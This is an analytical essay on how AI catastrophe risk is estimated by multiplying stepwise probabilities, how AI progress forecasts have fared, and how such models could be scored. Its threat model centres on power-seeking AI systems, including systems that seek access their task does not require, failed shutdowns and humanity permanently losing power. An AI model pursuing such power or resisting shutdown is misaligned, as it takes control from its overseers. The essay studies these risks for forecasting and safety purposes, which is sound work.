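| Better safety methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that conditioning each number on the earlier failures avoided it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, arguing that the second and third rows rely on much of the same evidence, such as researchers' ability to inspect an AI system's written reasoning and correct its behaviour through training. If those methods had already failed in the second row, they could hardly justify 70% in the third.

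Together, the two rows imply a 91% chance that training or another safety method works. Harms suggested combining them into a single step and estimating its probability directly. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the probability in the third row from 70% to 30%, the final risk would rise from 2.6% to 6.0%.

Harms also showed how easily someone could use the method to reach a high estimate of risk. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next 100 years, and a 99% chance of surviving each year sounds reasonable. The risk over the century is then 63%. Few people would have a good reason to choose 99% over 99.9%, but with 99.9% the risk is only about 10%.

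Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the 2.6% estimate omitted, including misuse and a gradual loss of human influence. That estimate covered only AI acting against its makers' wishes. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put the risk of other AI catastrophes at about 8%, so 2.6% was not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

Yet Harms also relied on multiplying moderate probabilities to criticize the 60% in the fourth row, and the criticism is fair. A near miss prevents disaster only if several things go right, and Harms quoted the blogger's own observation that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all succeeding. Both sides seem to accept multiplication when they think the steps are separate.

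The double-counting criticism is the strongest because it identifies particular evidence that appears twice. Calling an estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show which number is wrong.

### What better questions can fix

The error from multiplying medians is the easiest to fix. Researchers should multiply each person's probabilities first and then combine the products. They can also ask people whose product differs greatly from their direct estimate to explain why. Good Judgment's survey included a question about such differences.

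Dependence is harder to handle, but researchers can ask forecasters to describe how the earlier steps could have come about before estimating the next one. They can also name a likely common cause, such as weak regulation, and ask for separate probabilities with and without it. Carlsmith favours turning such causes into premises. A common cause that nobody thinks of will still distort the final probability.

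Researchers could test for shading by giving different people versions of the same forecast with one, three or six steps. If the overall probability fell steadily as the number of steps grew, that would suggest people were giving each step too low a probability. The test wouldn't show what the overall probability should be, and if an analyst raised every number to compensate, the result would again depend on the analyst's opinion.

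To allow for omitted routes to catastrophe, researchers can estimate, for each premise, the chance of a catastrophe if that premise fails. This would have replaced Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two with several estimates that others could dispute. The method can't account for routes that nobody has imagined.

The evidence doesn't justify Yudkowsky's view that people should abandon the method altogether. Silver's forecast is a single case, chosen after a surprising result. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Nobody has shown that direct guesses about AI catastrophe are more accurate than multiplied estimates.

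Unlike other errors, compounding is inherent in multiplication. Simulation can show how uncertain the total is, and averaging several complete estimates can dilute one bad number, but neither makes a product less sensitive to its parts. If six probabilities have independent errors, each has to be within a factor of about 1.33 of its true value for the product to typically be within a factor of two. A step with a true probability of 60% would need an estimate between 45% and 80%, or between about 53% and 67% if all the errors were in the same direction. In the first round of the superforecaster review, answers on whether humanity would permanently lose power ranged from 0% to 70%.

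## How can an AI risk model be tested before any catastrophe has happened?

Researchers can check an AI risk model's early steps, such as how capable AI becomes and how much companies gain from it, against real outcomes, because some of these can be observed every year. So far, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Researchers can also check whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another and with those of rival models. These checks can reveal bad estimates but can't prove that an estimate is right, and they leave the model's final steps almost untested.

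### Where the comparison with instability forecasting weakens

PITF's researchers fitted their model to 117 onsets of political instability. AI risk modellers have no catastrophes to fit a model to, so they can't estimate from outcomes how much any step matters.

Outcomes also arrive much more slowly. PITF's test on 1995–2004 had about 125 outcomes a year, one for each country that either had an onset or stayed stable. A model of AI catastrophe by 2070 gets one outcome, more than 40 years from now, and even that may not show which estimate was better. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% implies a 95% chance of no catastrophe, and Soares's estimate of 77% implies a 23% chance. If no catastrophe happens, that would favour Carlsmith's estimate over Soares's by about four to one, but it would barely help in choosing between 5% and 1%, since both make that outcome very likely.

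PITF could compare each unstable country with three stable ones from the same region. Some early steps in an AI risk model also have several cases to compare, because many companies build AI systems and many governments regulate them. The last steps concern humanity as a whole, so there is no other case to compare with.

AI also changes faster than countries do. A country's infant mortality barely moves in a year or two. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2% when forecasters began answering a survey about 2025 AI progress and about 41% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It was 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

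In both fields, a warning that leads people to prevent the event looks like a false alarm. A modeller can partly avoid this by attaching a condition, such as "a 10% chance by 2030 if no law requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA". If a government passes the law, the forecast becomes void instead of wrong. But a modeller could excuse any failed forecast by claiming that the warning prevented the event, so the forecast should list in advance which actions would void it.

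### How forecasts of AI progress have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the results AI systems achieved on four tests.

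| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single error about the speed of AI progress would explain all four failures, so they shouldn't be counted as separate. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give the combined result a probability of one in 32,000. The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology, because they expected far more progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

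Later forecasts had mixed results. The table includes some from the 421-respondent survey about 2025 and one from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025.

| Forecasters | Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey about 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified (software problems), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
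| Survey about 2025 | Cybench (hacking exercises), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey about 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Survey about 2025 | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
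| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Year AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 |

The figures for software tasks come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Before the survey closed, AI had almost reached the experts' figure for the end of the year.

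The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). That September, OpenAI announced a solution to one, according to Todd.

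Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to grade and had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the selection could favour forecasts that were too slow. But the tournament's organisers chose their questions in 2022, and forecasters underestimated progress on those too. The survey's benchmark forecasts were more accurate, perhaps because its respondents were unusually bullish. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

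Even forecasters who expected fast progress sometimes underestimated it. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. He had often chosen a figure halfway between the trends before and after progress sped up in 2024. This is the reference class problem again, since he had to decide which years were comparable.

Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027, overestimated its pace in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

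Scoring a model fairly also requires comparing it with a simple rule, as the VIEWS competitions showed. On the 38 resolved tournament questions, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicts no change nor one that extends the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. An AI risk modeller who predicts next year's benchmark scores should therefore publish a trend forecast alongside the prediction.

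When many questions depend on one uncertain event, a forecaster can also top the ranking by treating that event as certain, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Many AI forecasting questions depend on the speed of progress, so someone who always bets on rapid progress will score very well in years when progress is fast. Paleka and colleagues also show that average Brier scores, where lower is better, can hide skill at predicting rare events. In their example, half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. Perfect forecasts of the rare events alone give an average score of about 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the 50% questions alone gives about 0.10. Researchers should therefore score rare incidents separately from benchmark results.

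### What the misses mean for the timing step

Carlsmith's first premise, that power-seeking systems become feasible by 2070, depends directly on the speed of AI progress. The misses are a good reason to raise its probability, but even raising it from 65% to 100%, with the other figures unchanged, would increase the total only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

The panel's latest answers are close to Carlsmith's figure. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that, if they do, it will be by 2065. Multiplying the two gives about a 60% chance by 2065. This is a rough estimate, because it multiplies medians and because AGI isn't the same as the systems Carlsmith considers. It is more likely to be too low than too high, since forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

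Faster progress could also change the later premises by leaving less time for safety research and new laws. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI abilities, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society under several hypothetical scenarios of faster AI progress. That is too few people to settle the matter, but AI risk modellers could ask the same kind of question about how the fourth or fifth premise would change if capable systems arrived ten years early.

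Otherwise, errors in forecasting AI capability are weak evidence about the later premises. A forecaster who misjudges how well AI does mathematics can still be right about whether governments will shut down a dangerous system. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated its abilities.

One result is closer to the later steps. Respondents to the survey about 2025 gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year, and OpenAI did. Many hadn't expected AI to give useful help to people with only basic training. But the rating covers what a model could help someone do, so it is still little evidence of how many people will try or succeed.

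### Asking for the same quantity in two ways

A modeller can ask people to estimate the total risk directly and the probability of each step, then compare their direct estimate with the total the steps imply. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave both kinds of estimate, and for a few of them the two totals differed enormously.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this comparison to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is, based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 50% chance, B a 40% chance if A happens, and both together a 10% chance. The first two numbers imply a 20% chance of both. If the forecaster accepted bets at these odds, a trader could pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if both events happen, sell a combination of bets on the separate steps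 with the same payout for 20 cents, and keep 10 cents whatever happened.

They applied ten such checks to forecasts by 2024 language models on questions settled within months. Models with more consistent conditional probabilities also forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9. That is encouraging for AI risk models, where every step after the first is conditional. But more capable language models are probably better at both consistency and accuracy, so the correlation might not hold among human experts who disagree about AI.

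When researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency, other kinds remained and accuracy didn't improve. If the probabilities of the steps in a risk model multiply to 2% but the direct estimate is 10%, raising the step probabilities to close the gap would only hide the problem. It is better to find out which step, or which route to catastrophe that the steps leave out, accounts for the difference.

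Another check is to estimate the risk with and without a possible common cause, such as strong regulation, and see whether the weighted average matches the estimate of total risk. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 5%, the chance of strong regulation at 40%, and the risk at 2% with strong regulation and 10% without it. The last three numbers imply a total of 6.8% (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%), so at least one of the four is wrong. The wording of these questions matters because governments might regulate strongly in response to AI that had already become dangerous. The risk given strong regulation could then be high even if the regulation helped.

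Forecasters can also check whether their estimates for different time periods are consistent. A steady risk of 10% every five years adds up to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave estimates for longer periods that were too low by this standard. The risk from AI may not be steady, but people whose estimates hardly grow over longer periods should be able to explain why they expect the danger to fade.

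Consistency has an obvious limit as a test. Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% can both be perfectly consistent, and they can't both be right.

AI forecasters could make these checks much cheaper, since they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that they did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute is now also using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study conditional forecasts. Researchers can replay the same game thousands of times, or reload it and change one thing, to see how often each outcome happens. They could ask forecasters to estimate the chance of an outcome both directly and step by step, then check which estimate was closer to the actual frequency. A game is much simpler than the world, but it provides the repeated outcomes that AI risk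 lacks.

### Comparing rival decompositions

A careful modeller would break the risk down in several ways, because a single breakdown gives only one estimate. One model could use Carlsmith's six premises, a second could estimate the risk for each year and add it up, and a third could list what humanity needs to survive. Ideally, separate teams would design the models, and the same people would then supply the estimates for all of them.

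The table shows invented results for three people.

| Forecaster | Six steps | Risk per year | Conditions for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 30% | 60% |

Here, switching structures changes each person's answer by a factor of four, but people using the same structure differ by a factor of 15. Most of the disagreement would therefore be about AI itself, and more work on the structure would do little to reduce it. If the two factors were reversed, a report that gave only one structure would be badly misleading.

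Karger and colleagues did a similar calculation for their panel's forecasts and found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A report that gave only the spread of the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out much of the uncertainty.

The spread between rival models is best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because all three models could omit the same route to catastrophe. Similarly, early warning systems that use the same public data can agree on the wrong countries. Close agreement is reassuring only if the teams worked separately and used different evidence.

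### When to re-estimate

PITF's model lost accuracy as the causes of instability changed, and an AI risk model could go out of date much sooner. The modeller should set dates for re-estimating it, perhaps every six months, because a busy modeller may otherwise leave old numbers in place. The modeller should also name in advance the events that would trigger an earlier revision, to avoid revising only after news that supports an existing opinion.

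Some forecasters already revisit their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. The superforecasters' average answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a plan to regularly update a forecast of when AI will automate coding as new evidence comes in. It also shows how easily such schedules slip, because other publications and changes to the model delayed that update.

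Not every surprise should count as a trigger. Suppose a modeller publishes 90% ranges for five indicators, such as benchmark scores and revenue. If the ranges are right and the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one lands outside its range is 41%, but the chance that two or more do is only 8%. Two misses in the same direction would therefore be a sensible trigger. But because the indicators share causes, two or more misses are more likely than the 8% figure suggests, and the modeller should look for a single explanation before changing several numbers.

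Modellers also need to keep every old version, because readers can judge a forecast fairly only if they can see which version came first and what changed. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI's ability to complete long coding tasks was improving at 1.04 times the speed of the central forecast from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the speed of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

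### Whether success on early steps carries over

The most serious objection to this scoring is that the early steps may be a poor guide to the last ones. Nuclear engineers have faced a version of this problem. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 multiplied component failure rates, many of them based on good records, and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so that rate implies about one meltdown, but accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five reactor cores. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Even if the rate were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more separate accidents. But at Fukushima a single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors,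 and a shared cause like that can make a calculation wrong even when the rate for every component is correct.

For AI forecasts, the 2022 tournament offers a more direct test. Its organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with how worried people were about existential risk. With only 38 questions, luck may have blurred the difference between good and bad forecasters and hidden a real link. A better test will be possible in 2030, when the next large group of questions is settled.

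Few studies have followed forecasts for longer than that. Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. One set of questions covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the other covered where borders would change.

| Topic | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
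| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes of borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts were clearly better than non-experts at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, and both groups beat a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known beforehand. This suggests that long-range forecasting can sometimes work. But experts did no better than non-experts on border changes, and errors on those forecasts grew about 2.5 times as fast with time. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers during the period.

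AI capability is measured regularly and follows fairly steady trends, so it seems closer to the subjects where knowledge helps forecasters. How governments and companies would respond to an AI disaster seems closer to a border conflict, where knowledge helps less. These comparisons are guesses, but if they hold, a forecaster's accuracy on the first step of a risk model is little reason to trust their forecast of the fifth.

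The same forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war, which, like AI catastrophe, didn't happen while they were being scored. In 1997 the experts on nuclear proliferation put the 25-year risk at 11% and the others put it at 18%, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Each year without an AI catastrophe will likewise improve the scores of people who gave it a low probability, whether or not they understood the danger.

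### A testing plan for six steps

The table applies these tests to Carlsmith's six premises. The modeller would publish a 90% range for each measurable quantity before the period began. The dollar thresholds are only examples.

| Premise, in brief | Evidence available now | What would count as a miss | When researchers could score it | What would trigger revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power-seeking systems become feasible | Benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can complete | A year-end result outside the published range | Every year | Two indicators miss in the same direction |
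| 2. People have strong reasons to build them | Revenue and spending on AI systems that plan and act by themselves | Their share of AI revenue falls outside the range | Every year | Narrow tools without broad planning take over most of the valuable work |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | Tests of whether systems seek access that their task doesn't require | The share of systems that do so falls outside the range | At each major model release, but only for behaviour in tests | A system that passed the tests seeks such access in real use |
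| 4. Some systems cause about $1 trillion of damage | Incident reports, mostly without a count of uses | The number of incidents above $10 million falls outside the range | Every year for small incidents; the premise itself only if it happens, or in 2070 | A first confirmed case above $1 billion in which a system sought power |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | No direct evidence; some from how people contain smaller incidents | People take longer to shut down a faulty system than the range allows | After each serious incident; the premise itself too late to be useful | A failed shutdown, or a new and tested power to order one |
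| 6. That loss drastically reduces the value of the future | Ethical arguments | None | Never | An argument that changes the modeller's mind |

Regular scoring would closely test only the first two premises. If years of scores showed that both were certain to come true, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%, the product of the other four probabilities, which the scores would have barely tested.
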